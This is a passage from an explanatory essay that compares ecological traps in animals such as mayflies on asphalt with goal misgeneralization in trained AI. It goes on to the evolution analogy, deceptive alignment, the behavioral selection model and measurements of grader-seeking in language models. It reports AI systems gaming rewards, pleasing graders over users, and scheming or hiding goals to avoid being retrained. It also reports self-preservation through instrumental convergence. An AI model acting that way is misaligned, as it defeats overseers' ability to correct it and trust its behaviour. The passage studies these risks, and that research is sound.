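| Dry asphalt | 26% | 31% | Yes |
| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | Hardly any |
| Shiny white plastic | 98% | 8% | Hardly any |
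| Aluminum foil | 100% | 3% | Hardly any |

The cloth was as dark and as warm as the black plastic, so neither darkness nor warmth can explain the difference. When the researchers slowly moved the plastic, the swarm followed it. When they held it upright, the reflected light no longer vibrated horizontally, and the mayflies ignored it.

In some places the road polarized light more strongly and evenly than the rippling creek did, so it could be a supernormal stimulus as well as a trap. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* cites a count of 1.5 million mayflies on one illuminated road surface in a single night.

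### How to show that something is a trap

*Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) defined an evolutionary trap as a case where a cue no longer predicts the outcome it used to, because humans have suddenly changed the environment. The cue can guide any decision, such as what to eat or when to breed. If the decision is about where to live, biologists call the trap an ecological trap.

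Robertson and Hutto say that to demonstrate an ecological trap, a researcher must show that animals prefer a habitat where they survive or reproduce less well than in another, or that they like the two habitats equally despite this difference. They call the first case a severe trap, because it draws animals away from better habitats, and the second an equal-preference trap.

Either kind can arise because a poor habitat becomes more attractive, an attractive habitat becomes worse, or both. Indigo buntings like forest edges, and both changes happened when researchers cut forest into shapes with extra edge. The patches attracted more older males but also attracted predators, and birds that nested there raised fewer young.

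Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers that had been presented or cited as evidence of ecological traps. Only five met all three criteria, and two of those lacked replication. The most common problem was measuring preference, which only eight papers did adequately. Many inferred preference from how crowded each habitat was, but weaker animals may crowd into a poor habitat because stronger ones keep them out of a good one.

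They count the mayfly study among the five and call the road a severe trap. That may go slightly too far, because the choice experiments compared materials on the road and didn't compare the road with the creek. The experiments establish which cue the mayflies use, and the eggs on the asphalt establish the harm, but it is less certain whether mayflies prefer a road to a nearby stream.

### Escape by learning or evolution

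An animal can learn to avoid a trap only if it survives its mistake, faces the same choice again and can connect the choice with the outcome. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) describes how often these conditions fail. A frog that lays eggs in a pond and leaves never sees the pond dry up. Gannets that follow fishing boats immediately get an easy meal of discarded fish, which strengthens the habit even though the fish is poor food for their chicks.

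Some animals avoid the mistake without learning. Prey whose ancestors lived among many kinds of predators are more likely to flee from an unfamiliar one. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* suggests that animals that use several cues may also be safer, because all the cues would have to be wrong at once to mislead them.

Evolution can also remove the response, but it may be too slow. Suppose that 1,000 insects in a population of a million avoid roads, and that their offspring do too. The avoiders multiply by 1.2 each generation, while the rest halve in number. The population falls to about 7,100 after nine generations and then recovers, because by then most of the insects are avoiders. A population that began with 10,000 insects, including ten avoiders, would fall to about 71 and might die out by chance. Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a population may become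 too small before it adapts.

Whether a population survives an ecological trap also depends on how the trap arose. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) models this with the Price equation and finds that extinction is more likely when an existing habitat gets worse than when people add a new, attractive but harmful one. It also finds that rapid evolution has substantial potential to save populations.

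Selection works only on heritable differences. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) selected spider mites for their choice of host plant over ten generations. At the end, the mites still chose cucumber over tomato, even though that choice had become maladaptive.

People can sometimes change a cue when animals can't change their response to it. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports tests of a surface that is textured like a rose petal and polarizes light less than smooth black plastic. The textured surface attracted fewer mayflies than the plastic when it had a glassy coating, and almost none without the coating.

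### The agent that ran past the coin

AI researchers have produced similar failures on purpose. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained model keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

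The team trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

Success rates in this game can be misleading, because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

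Varied training doesn't always help so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When they placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was.

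Different parts of one system can also learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent has an "actor", which chooses its moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was beside the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to run right, although the reward was for reaching the coin.

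### What counts as a misgeneralized goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term for any kind of learning. A model misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it has the abilities needed for the intended task but its behavior fits a different task. The model counts as having an ability if a little further tuning would bring that ability out. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want to achieve it.

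One example is an agent that earns reward by visiting colored spheres in the right order. During training it had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of ability. When they gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skillfully and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them.

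The competent agent did worse in that test than an incompetent one, which would have scored about zero. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a related point about agents that plan. If an agent misjudges which outcomes are good, a more accurate model of the world may only help it reach the wrong outcome.

An agent can learn an unintended goal even when its training contains enough information to distinguish that goal from the intended one. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, agents are rewarded for collecting apples but never for collecting shields, which protect them from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after all the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step games did not.

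*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows why occasional counterexamples may have little effect. Suppose one level in 1,000 has its coin in an unusual place, and collecting a coin earns a reward of 10. An agent that always runs right averages 9.99, so training for a high average would barely change its behavior. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward, and in the unusual level it is 10. Training that minimizes the largest expected regret therefore concentrates on such levels. The paper finds that this reduces goal misgeneralization, though current methods don't prevent every case.

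### Language models

Shah and colleagues found an early example in Gopher, a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2021. They gave it ten worked examples in which it had to ask a user for the values of two letters before doing a sum. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. Gopher could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as though it had to ask at least one question first.

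*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer parallel to CoinRun. The models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. They learned to choose answers by position instead of correctness, and their behavior also changed on kinds of questions outside the training data. Every training label was correct, just as the coin was at the end of every training level in CoinRun.

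In emergent misalignment, developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice, and it then behaves badly in many unrelated situations. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this with goal misgeneralization as unintended generalization. But a model that learned from harmful advice doesn't fit Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, because it received bad feedback and the definition is meant for models that received correct feedback. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that the proxy can also be the grading process itself.

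### Comparing the cases

The table sets the animals beside the trained agents.

| Case | What selection or training favored | What stood in for it | How they came apart | What corrected the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewel beetles | Mating with females | Probably color and reflections | People threw away bottles | Nothing yet shown |
| Mayflies | Laying eggs in water | Horizontally polarized light | People built roads and solar panels | Surfaces that polarize less |
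| CoinRun agent | Reaching the coin | The right-hand end of the level | Researchers moved the coin | Random coin positions in some training levels |
| Shield-collecting agent | Collecting apples safely | Collecting shields | The monsters were gone | Longer training games |

The comparison between animals and trained models is weakest where it would matter most, because an evolutionary trap shows that a cue has failed but not necessarily that the animal has a different goal. A mayfly on a road might be seeking water and mistaking the asphalt for it, seeking polarized light, or carrying out a routine that polarized light triggers. The mayflies in Hungary laid their eggs on the dry road even after touching it repeatedly, which makes it less likely that they were seeking water, though they may not be able to tell asphalt from water by touch.

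The CoinRun agent is ambiguous in the same way. Langosco and colleagues allow that an agent might pursue coins but fail to recognize one in an unfamiliar place. Shah and colleagues' definition covers both this agent and one that does not pursue coins, because it concerns only behavior.

Another of Langosco's experiments is harder to explain as a failure to recognize objects. An agent earned reward for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests. Keys and chests looked the same as before, and the agent could still open chests. It had apparently come to value keys for their own sake, or at least to follow a rule that prioritized them.

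The corrections also differ. Placing coins at random positions in the training levels is like giving an animal ancestors that lived in a more varied world, which nobody can do for the mayflies already swarming over a road. But selection continues to act on mayflies once the road exists, while a model whose training has ended doesn't change until its developers train it again.

Shah and colleagues also studied an agent whose training never ended. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until a few trees grew back and it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back after the last one was cut, the agent still cut them all down, after which further training couldn't help.

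## What human evolution shows about trained AI, and what it does not

AI researchers compare trained models with humans more often than with any other animal. We have inherited our ancestors' liking for sex and sweet food, but we also have contraceptives and artificial sweeteners. A mayfly on a road may be mistaking asphalt for water, but a person who uses a contraceptive usually knows exactly what it does, so a misleading cue can't explain the choice.

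### The argument in premises

1. Natural selection shaped humans by favoring whatever raised their inclusive fitness, which counts effects on relatives' reproduction as well as one's own.
2. Humans became capable planners, but they don't value inclusive fitness for its own sake.
3. Training shapes AI models in a similar way, by favoring whatever scores well on the training objective.
4. So training can produce capable models that don't value the training objective.

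Hubinger and colleagues set out an influential version of this argument in 2019. They call natural selection, or the training process, the "base optimizer". If its product also searches for ways to achieve a goal, they call that product a "mesa-optimizer". Human brains are mesa-optimizers on this account, and a decision not to have children may be a case where their goals depart from what selection favored. Hubinger and colleagues describe the comparison as "to some extent, an existence proof". An existence proof needs only one case, so it supports the conclusion that a trained model's goals can depart from what training favored, but not that they are likely to.

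Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point extend to fields far from its training, such as bioengineering, but that its good behavior won't. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and points to human evolution as a precedent. Humans reached the moon although selection had never favored rocket engineers. Yet when they became able to reason about inclusive fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares argues that abilities extend further because many tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, which helps with almost any goal, while nothing comparable pulls the goal itself toward what developers want.

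Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they conclude that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases them as arguing that we can predict little about what a mind will want in other settings from knowing that selection or training produced it, just as it would have been hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception.

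The conclusion has therefore changed from a claim about what training can do to a stronger one about what we should expect it to do. Most of the objections are to the stronger claim.

### Whether selection had a goal to pass on

Critics object that the first premise makes fitness sound like a fixed target, like winning for a program that learns to play Go. Fitness only measures how strongly selection favors a trait, and the favored traits keep changing. Among the *E. coli* strains described earlier, selection favors making a toxin when sensitive bacteria are common and not making it when resistant bacteria are common. If humans never had a single target, they can't have failed to adopt it. A reward that always favors the same result might also teach a goal more reliably than selection did.

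Defenders reply that particular Go tactics also stop earning reward once opponents learn to counter them. They say the argument needs only broad drives, such as curiosity and the fear of death, which don't specify what to do. These drives can lead to very different behavior as people learn more about the world. People have always hated disease, for example, but they didn't eradicate one, smallpox, until the twentieth century. The critics answer that people from any earlier age would have understood that project and probably welcomed it. If an AI system's drives carried over to new situations in this way, we might be happy with the result.

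The objection shows that the first premise is wrong as worded, but the weak conclusion still follows if we say instead that selection favored people who left more descendants. A consistent reward also doesn't guarantee that a system will learn the intended goal, as the CoinRun agent showed.

### What a genome can pass on

Another objection concerns the third premise. Training usually adjusts all of a model's parameters directly. Natural selection adjusts a genome of about 3 billion letters, which is too small to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. The genome can specify a way of learning and a set of rewards, such as the pleasure of eating sugar, and each brain then learns from its own experience.

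A person in a modern city therefore differs from the CoinRun agent in its new levels. The person is a new learner who has had modern experiences since birth, and who likes ice cream because eating it was rewarding. On this view, the human case shows that rewards diverged from fitness, rather than that a learner's goals diverged from its rewards.

The same difference may explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.3 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genome once. Most animals' learning is lost when they die, but humans pass some of theirs on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information more than 100,000 times as fast as selection does. AI developers already preserve what a model learns during training, so they can't get a similar jump by starting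 to preserve it.

This undermines human history as evidence for a sharp left turn, though AI abilities could still jump for another reason, such as AI systems speeding up AI research. It is less reassuring about goals, because developers choose rewards that stand in for what they want, and those rewards can fail too.

Developers have one clear advantage over natural selection. They can watch a model as it learns, collect new data and correct the reward, whereas selection couldn't intervene during anyone's lifetime. Soares accepts that people who can foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection did, but he isn't hopeful about current proposals.

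### Goals that our ancestors couldn't have had

Our ancestors couldn't have wanted inclusive fitness, because nobody had the concept until Hamilton introduced it in 1964. Selection can't strengthen a desire that nobody can have, so we shouldn't be surprised that humans ended up with other goals.

Language models, by contrast, first learn from enormous amounts of human text, much of which describes what people want. By the time developers start to reward particular behavior, a model can already represent their intentions, and training could strengthen a tendency to act on them.

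Soares points out that people now have the concept of inclusive fitness, yet they aren't tempted to rewire their brains so that they eat only to increase their fitness. This shows that learning about an objective isn't enough to make someone value it. But it doesn't show what selection would have done if the concept had been available all along. Only two or three generations have passed since the concept was introduced in 1964, and most people in them have never heard of it. We can therefore learn little from the human case about learners that understand the objective while training is still shaping them.

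A model's understanding of what its developers want could also be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that knows the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal. Researchers can study models directly to investigate whether training makes them value their developers' intentions or merely use their knowledge of those intentions.

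### Birth rates and population size

Some critics reject the pessimistic reading of the second premise because humans are enormously successful by population size, with more than 8 billion alive today. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that people and their livestock make up over 96% of the total mass of mammals. The critics say we should be pleased if AI systems served our goals as well as humans have served "evolution's".

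Birth rates seem to support the other side. Women averaged about five children in the 1960s and now average a little over two. In more than half of all countries, the average is below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is a third smaller than the one before.

The fall in birth rates overstates the fall in fitness, because more children now survive to adulthood. In many past populations, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, so a mother of five might have seen fewer than three grow up. Infant mortality then fell in one country after another, and birth rates fell somewhat later. A fall in births doesn't by itself show that people have stopped wanting children.

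The better evidence is that people have far fewer children than they could. Most couples in rich countries could raise many more than two children to adulthood but choose not to. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would be eager to donate sperm, but few men donate. On the other hand, many people go through years of fertility treatment to have a child, and adoptive parents love children who aren't related to them. So people often value children very highly, but not because children carry their alleles.

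Population size doesn't settle the question either. Selection depends on relative fitness, which averages 1 whether a population is growing or shrinking. The human population grew, at least for a few centuries, largely as a side effect of better food, sanitation and medicine, which people wanted for their own sake.

The success of a whole species is also a poor guide to what one powerful system would do. Billions of people have different goals, and the extreme ones partly cancel out. Even some who consider humans a success accept that the comparison does not hold if a single AI system quickly takes control of the world, which they liken to one medieval person suddenly gaining magical powers.

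### What the example adds

If good performance in training is compatible with many goals, as it was for the maze-runner that might have been seeking doors or red things, then we have reason to worry about unintended goals without knowing anything about human evolution. The human case is one more illustration, and arguably a strange choice of warning, because people would probably be more dangerous if they cared only about spreading their alleles.

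Some human values look mildly reassuring. People who killed at random would often have been killed or cast out by their neighbors, and most people now have a strong aversion to killing. That aversion has partly carried over to new situations, though people seem to find it easier to kill with a drone than with a rock.

This objection is hard to answer, because the argument rests mostly on the general point. Humans are still a useful counterexample to the assumption that a capable learner will end up with the simplest goal that fits its training, and that this goal will be the training objective. The CoinRun agent is another counterexample, but it can't plan or think about its own goals as humans can. A single example of either kind isn't enough to estimate how often learned goals differ from training objectives.

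### Learning within a lifetime

We can avoid some of these problems by comparing a model's training with what one person learns in a lifetime. The genome then corresponds to the code and rewards that developers write.

| | Selection as training | Lifetime learning as training |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Natural selection | A brain learning from experience |
| What it favors | Inclusive fitness | Innate rewards, such as sweetness and relief from pain |
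| Product | Adult humans | Adult humans |
| What the product wants | Children, food, sex, friendship | Particular foods, people and projects |

If an engineer had designed the human brain 100,000 years ago so that people would leave many descendants, she would have included pain to keep them from injury, a taste for sugar to make them eat well, and curiosity to make them explore. Today she would find people at home exploring imaginary landscapes in video games, and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Like an AI developer, she would have chosen the rewards and the learning method but not the goals people learned.

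The mismatch is less dramatic when AI training is compared to learning within a human lifetime. People mostly want the things they have found rewarding. They seldom want only the reward itself, and many would refuse a machine that gave them constant pleasure and nothing else. But drug addiction shows that some people do come to pursue something close to the reward. The lifetime comparison therefore leaves open whether a trained model would pursue the things it was rewarded for or something close to the reward itself.

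The engineer also left people alone for 100,000 years, which no developer has to do with a model. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* proposes a replacement for the comparison with evolution. It finds reasons for both reassurance and concern, but its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous AI systems will be and how closely people will supervise them.

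### Competition among AI systems

Selection can also act on finished AI systems, because companies copy some and abandon others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that this selection will favor selfish systems, which pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it usually produces selfish behavior. Even if some developers build considerate systems, he expects less considerate ones from other developers to outcompete them.

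In one example, Hendrycks compares an agent that never breaks the law with one told only not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better. Even a small advantage could be enough for it to spread. If companies copied it 5% more often in each generation, its share of the population would rise from 1% to 57% in 100 generations. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually take minutes.

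If customers and regulators punished lawbreaking enough that companies copied that agent 5% less often, it would almost disappear in the same time. Much of the dispute is about which of these pressures will be stronger.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems vary, inherit features from earlier systems and differ in success, which is all that a minimal definition of natural selection requires. But they argue that selfishness comes from blind selection, and that AI development is closer to domestication, in which people decide which individuals reproduce. Breeders have made most dogs friendly by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. Competition between companies needn't change this, because customers may prefer safe products. Airlines compete fiercely, for example, and flying has become much safer.

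They don't claim that domesticated systems must be safe. An army could breed lethal ones, as some people have bred vicious dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves and competing without human control.

Their argument rebuts the claim that competition must produce selfishness. But people can also breed for aggression without meaning to, as chicken breeders probably did when they selected the individual hens that laid the most eggs. An AI company that chose its agents by profit alone could make the same mistake.

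Müller and colleagues argue in their reply to Boudry that developers can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behavior, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of revealing the failure. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged dogs by their outward behavior for millennia, knowing nothing about genetics. This shows that domestication can succeed without understanding, but a dog that turns out badly can do far less damage than a powerful AI system.

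A system might also behave well only because it knew that people were selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such deception presupposes selfishness, so it can't explain where selfishness comes from. But a system could have another reason to deceive. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that most warnings about dominant AI rely on "instrumental convergence", the idea that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal. If that idea is right, a system with any unintended goal might hide it to avoid being changed. Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper.

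Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This overlooks training, where a reply that fools the grader becomes more likely. Training can therefore favor deceptive behavior even if the model has no wish to survive.

The two sides are closer on policy. Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) add that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve on its own.

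### Which conclusions depend on the pairing

Despite every objection, human evolution supports the weak conclusion that a process can favor a result without creating a desire for it, even in a creature clever enough to understand what the process favored. Selection favored people who left more descendants, and it produced capable planners who mostly want other things. The conclusion holds even if selection had no target, and even though people love their children and now number in the billions.

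The stronger conclusions depend on how we match evolution to AI development. Predicting a sharp left turn from human history requires matching natural selection with training and ignoring culture. Predicting that models won't adopt their developers' goals requires treating them like human ancestors who couldn't represent fitness. The optimistic argument from population size has a similar weakness, because it compares a whole species with the AI systems we build, which may be few or have very similar goals. Hendrycks's prediction of selfish AI depends on whether the people choosing between systems can recognize selfishness and will give up some profit to avoid it.

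## What reinforcement learning selects for in language models

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming its goal. A reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, whether or not the model has any representation of reward.

Suppose a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin. If a computation like "when there is trash ahead, grab it" leads to reward, training strengthens it, and the trained robot may seek out trash without caring about reward. A model that understands rewards might still avoid some of them. People can know that cocaine would be intensely rewarding and decide never to try it, so they never become addicted.

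Turner's argument shows that training on reward doesn't automatically produce a model that wants reward. But thinking about how to get reward is also a computation, and if it leads to more reward, training will strengthen it too.

### Patterns that cause their own selection

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, developed this idea into the behavioral selection model. Its units are "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a language model. Betley also proposes describing language models in these terms. A pattern has more influence the more the language model's actions would change without it, and it gains influence when the behavior it causes earns reward.

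In this framework, a motivation is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to some result. Mallen uses the word to predict behavior and doesn't claim that the network has a separate part for each motivation.

We can work out which motivations training favors by tracing cause and effect. Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model that judges the code. The agent's actions affect the tests and the score, which determine the reward. The reward determines which patterns in the agent still have influence when people start using it, and those patterns can then affect the world. A motivation is maximally fit if a capable agent acting on it would earn as much reward as possible. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of maximally fit motivation.

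Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want a close cause of selection. One example is a reward-seeker, and another is an influence-seeker, which wants to keep its influence over the model's behavior after training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seekers have no special status among fitness-seekers, and that fitness-seekers of any kind are far from certain to arise.

Schemers, like the deceptively aligned models Hubinger and colleagues described, have a goal that being selected would help them achieve, such as a world full of paperclips.

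The remaining kind is a mixture of narrow motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge, that together earn the most reward. It resembles the tastes and fears that animals evolved instead of a desire for descendants.

| Motivation | During training | If offered reward for clearly unwanted behavior | If given an unwatched chance to gain power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Earns the most reward | Accepts | Probably acts as if someone might be grading |
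| Influence-seeking | Earns the most reward | Declines, to avoid being retrained | Probably keeps up its good behavior |
| Scheming | Earns the most reward | Probably declines | May take it |
| Mixture of narrow motivations | Earns the most reward | Depends on the mixture | Depends on the mixture |

All four agents behave the same way during training, so no amount of training data would tell us which one we have.

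The motivations developers intend are usually less fit because rewards contain mistakes. If one test in 50 expects a wrong answer, an agent that only wants to write correct code passes 98% of the tests, while each agent in the table passes all of them.

One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it may take a particular shortcut. A model that takes the shortcut is then following instructions, so the reward should strengthen obedience instead of a desire for reward. But *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) warns that the training might strengthen reward-seeking anyway and merely tie it to features of the environments where developers used the prompt. Puria argues that researchers can't yet predict which will happen.

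### What the selection model leaves out

Fitness can't fully explain how a trained model behaves, because training can reward only what the model tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without cheating in ways that would have been rewarded, because they never happened to try them. These models stay closer to the habits they learned from text.

Soubki and colleagues, for example, trained models on arithmetic questions that came with suggested answers, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right 75% of the time, two of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. Always following the suggestions earns only 75% of the available reward, yet a model trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. Following suggestions probably earned more reward early in training, before the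 model could do the arithmetic, and the model then kept following them.

A model's earlier tendencies also affect how likely it is to scheme. Some people expect models to scheme because so many long-term goals would lead to scheming. Critics reply that we can infer little from the number of possible goals unless we know which ones neural networks tend to learn.

Another criticism is that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection. A system that can think about its own motivations may revise them, as people sometimes do. Mallen accepts that reflection might be the main influence on the motivations of advanced AI.

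Developers also select models by testing them before release. They might catch a reward-seeker by offering it reward for bad behavior, then change its training. A schemer that recognized the test would pass it, so testing could favor scheming, the most dangerous motivation, unless developers had other ways to detect it.

### Selecting a character

According to a rival view, called the persona selection model, training selects a whole character. While learning to predict text, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people, and later training makes some of these characters more likely. A simple example is the small model that became Alice when researchers rewarded correct answers. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* draws on this view when it describes motivations as high-level features that a model uses to simulate personas.

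The two views can be combined, since a persona could be one of the patterns that training strengthens. But they tend to lead to different predictions about behavior that training never rewarded. If training selects a character, rewarding one of its habits should also bring out its others. For example, a model rewarded for cheating on coding tests might start lying in conversation, because both are typical of a dishonest person. If training instead selects narrow motivations, the model might cheat on tests but stay honest elsewhere.

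### When reward-seeking would win

*Physics of RL* describes a mathematical toy model of the competition between reward-seeking and other ways to earn reward. In each training environment, it divides a model's replies into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the share that do, a is their average reward and b is the average reward of the others, then

average reward = pa + (1 − p)b

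Training can change all three quantities, and the model gets better at each approach the more it uses it. If training follows the ordinary gradient, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²(a − b)

This equation has the square of p(1 − p) where the replicator equation has p(1 − p). The square is much smaller when p is near zero, so reward-seeking spreads very slowly while it is rare, even when it works better.

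Suppose that reward-seeking appears in 1 reply in 1,000, that it gets an average reward of 0.8 while other replies get 0.2, and that both approaches are equally easy to improve. In a single environment, the model gets plenty of practice at the ordinary approach. By the time the average reward for ordinary replies catches up with the average for reward-seeking, the share of reward-seeking replies has risen only from 0.1% to 0.1004%. After that, reward-seeking is at a disadvantage.

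Now suppose the model trains in many such environments at once. Any increase in reward-seeking carries over fully to all the others, but each ordinary skill is useful only where the model learned it. The pressure toward reward-seeking therefore grows with the number of environments, while each ordinary skill improves no faster than before. With these numbers, reward-seeking wins if there are more than about 260 environments, or about 2,600 if it starts at 1 reply in 10,000.

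*Physics of RL* calls this threshold the critical diversity. In its simulations too, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to win.

These results depend on the assumption that reward-seeking carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. Commenters pointed out that useful abilities such as arithmetic also carry over widely, so varied training may favor general competence as much as reward-seeking. The model also assumes that getting better at the ordinary approach doesn't help with the reward-seeking one, an assumption *Physics of RL* calls unrealistic. The paper proposes testing the predictions on language models built so that researchers can measure how well each approach works and how far it carries over.

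### Measuring what drives a trait

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the different pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, so developers can identify the source of an unwanted trait. The team tested it on multiple reinforcement learning pipelines.

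The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The toy model suggests this is because dividing the same amount of training among more environments gives each ordinary skill less practice, while a strategy that works everywhere gets as much as before.

The Price equation records how a trait changed without identifying those pressures. We can apply it to the toy model by treating the two kinds of reply as types and average reward as their trait. If p′, a′ and b′ are the values after an update, then

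change in average reward = (p′ − p)(a − b) + p′(a′ − a) + (1 − p′)(b′ − b)

The part with (a − b) is the selection term, which measures the effect of using one approach more often. The rest is the transmission term, which measures improvement within each approach. If p rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and b rises from 0.2 to 0.4, while a stays at 0.8, average reward rises by 0.20. Selection accounts for 0.03 of that gain, and the other 0.17 is transmission, because the model got better at its ordinary approach.

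Soubki and colleagues would divide the same change differently because their population consists of prompt–reply pairs. A given reply to a given prompt is always correct or always incorrect, so the transmission term is zero and selection among replies accounts for the whole 0.20. How much of a model's improvement counts as selection therefore depends on the choice of population.

In either version, the selection term combines every pressure on the model. For example, replies might become shorter both because a grader prefers short answers and because training penalizes length. The Price equation would give the total reduction in length, but a developer who wanted longer replies could not tell from it which pressure to change.

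### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A model's written reasoning sometimes refers to its grader. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a version of a model from late in training had to produce a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

But a model can act on such beliefs without writing them down. Højmark's team therefore measures reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior changes when the researchers change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model may not believe a statement in a prompt, so they fine-tune it on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks written as though the statement were true.

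Giving a model one new belief about what graders reward isn't enough to show whether it is trying to please them. Suppose the model reads documents saying that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python code, and then uses them more often. It might be trying to please the grader, but it might also have inferred that users like list comprehensions, or just have them in mind after reading about them.

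The researchers therefore train two copies of the model on opposite stories. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The other authority is the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European Union law. If f is the feature in question, then

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other authority opposes it) − (rate of f when the grader opposes f and the other authority prefers it)

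For example, if the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. If both copies use them 90% of the time, the gap is zero despite the high rate. The gap is negative when the model follows the other authority.

Højmark's team applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On three harmless choices of coding style, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small and changed less. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more responsive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

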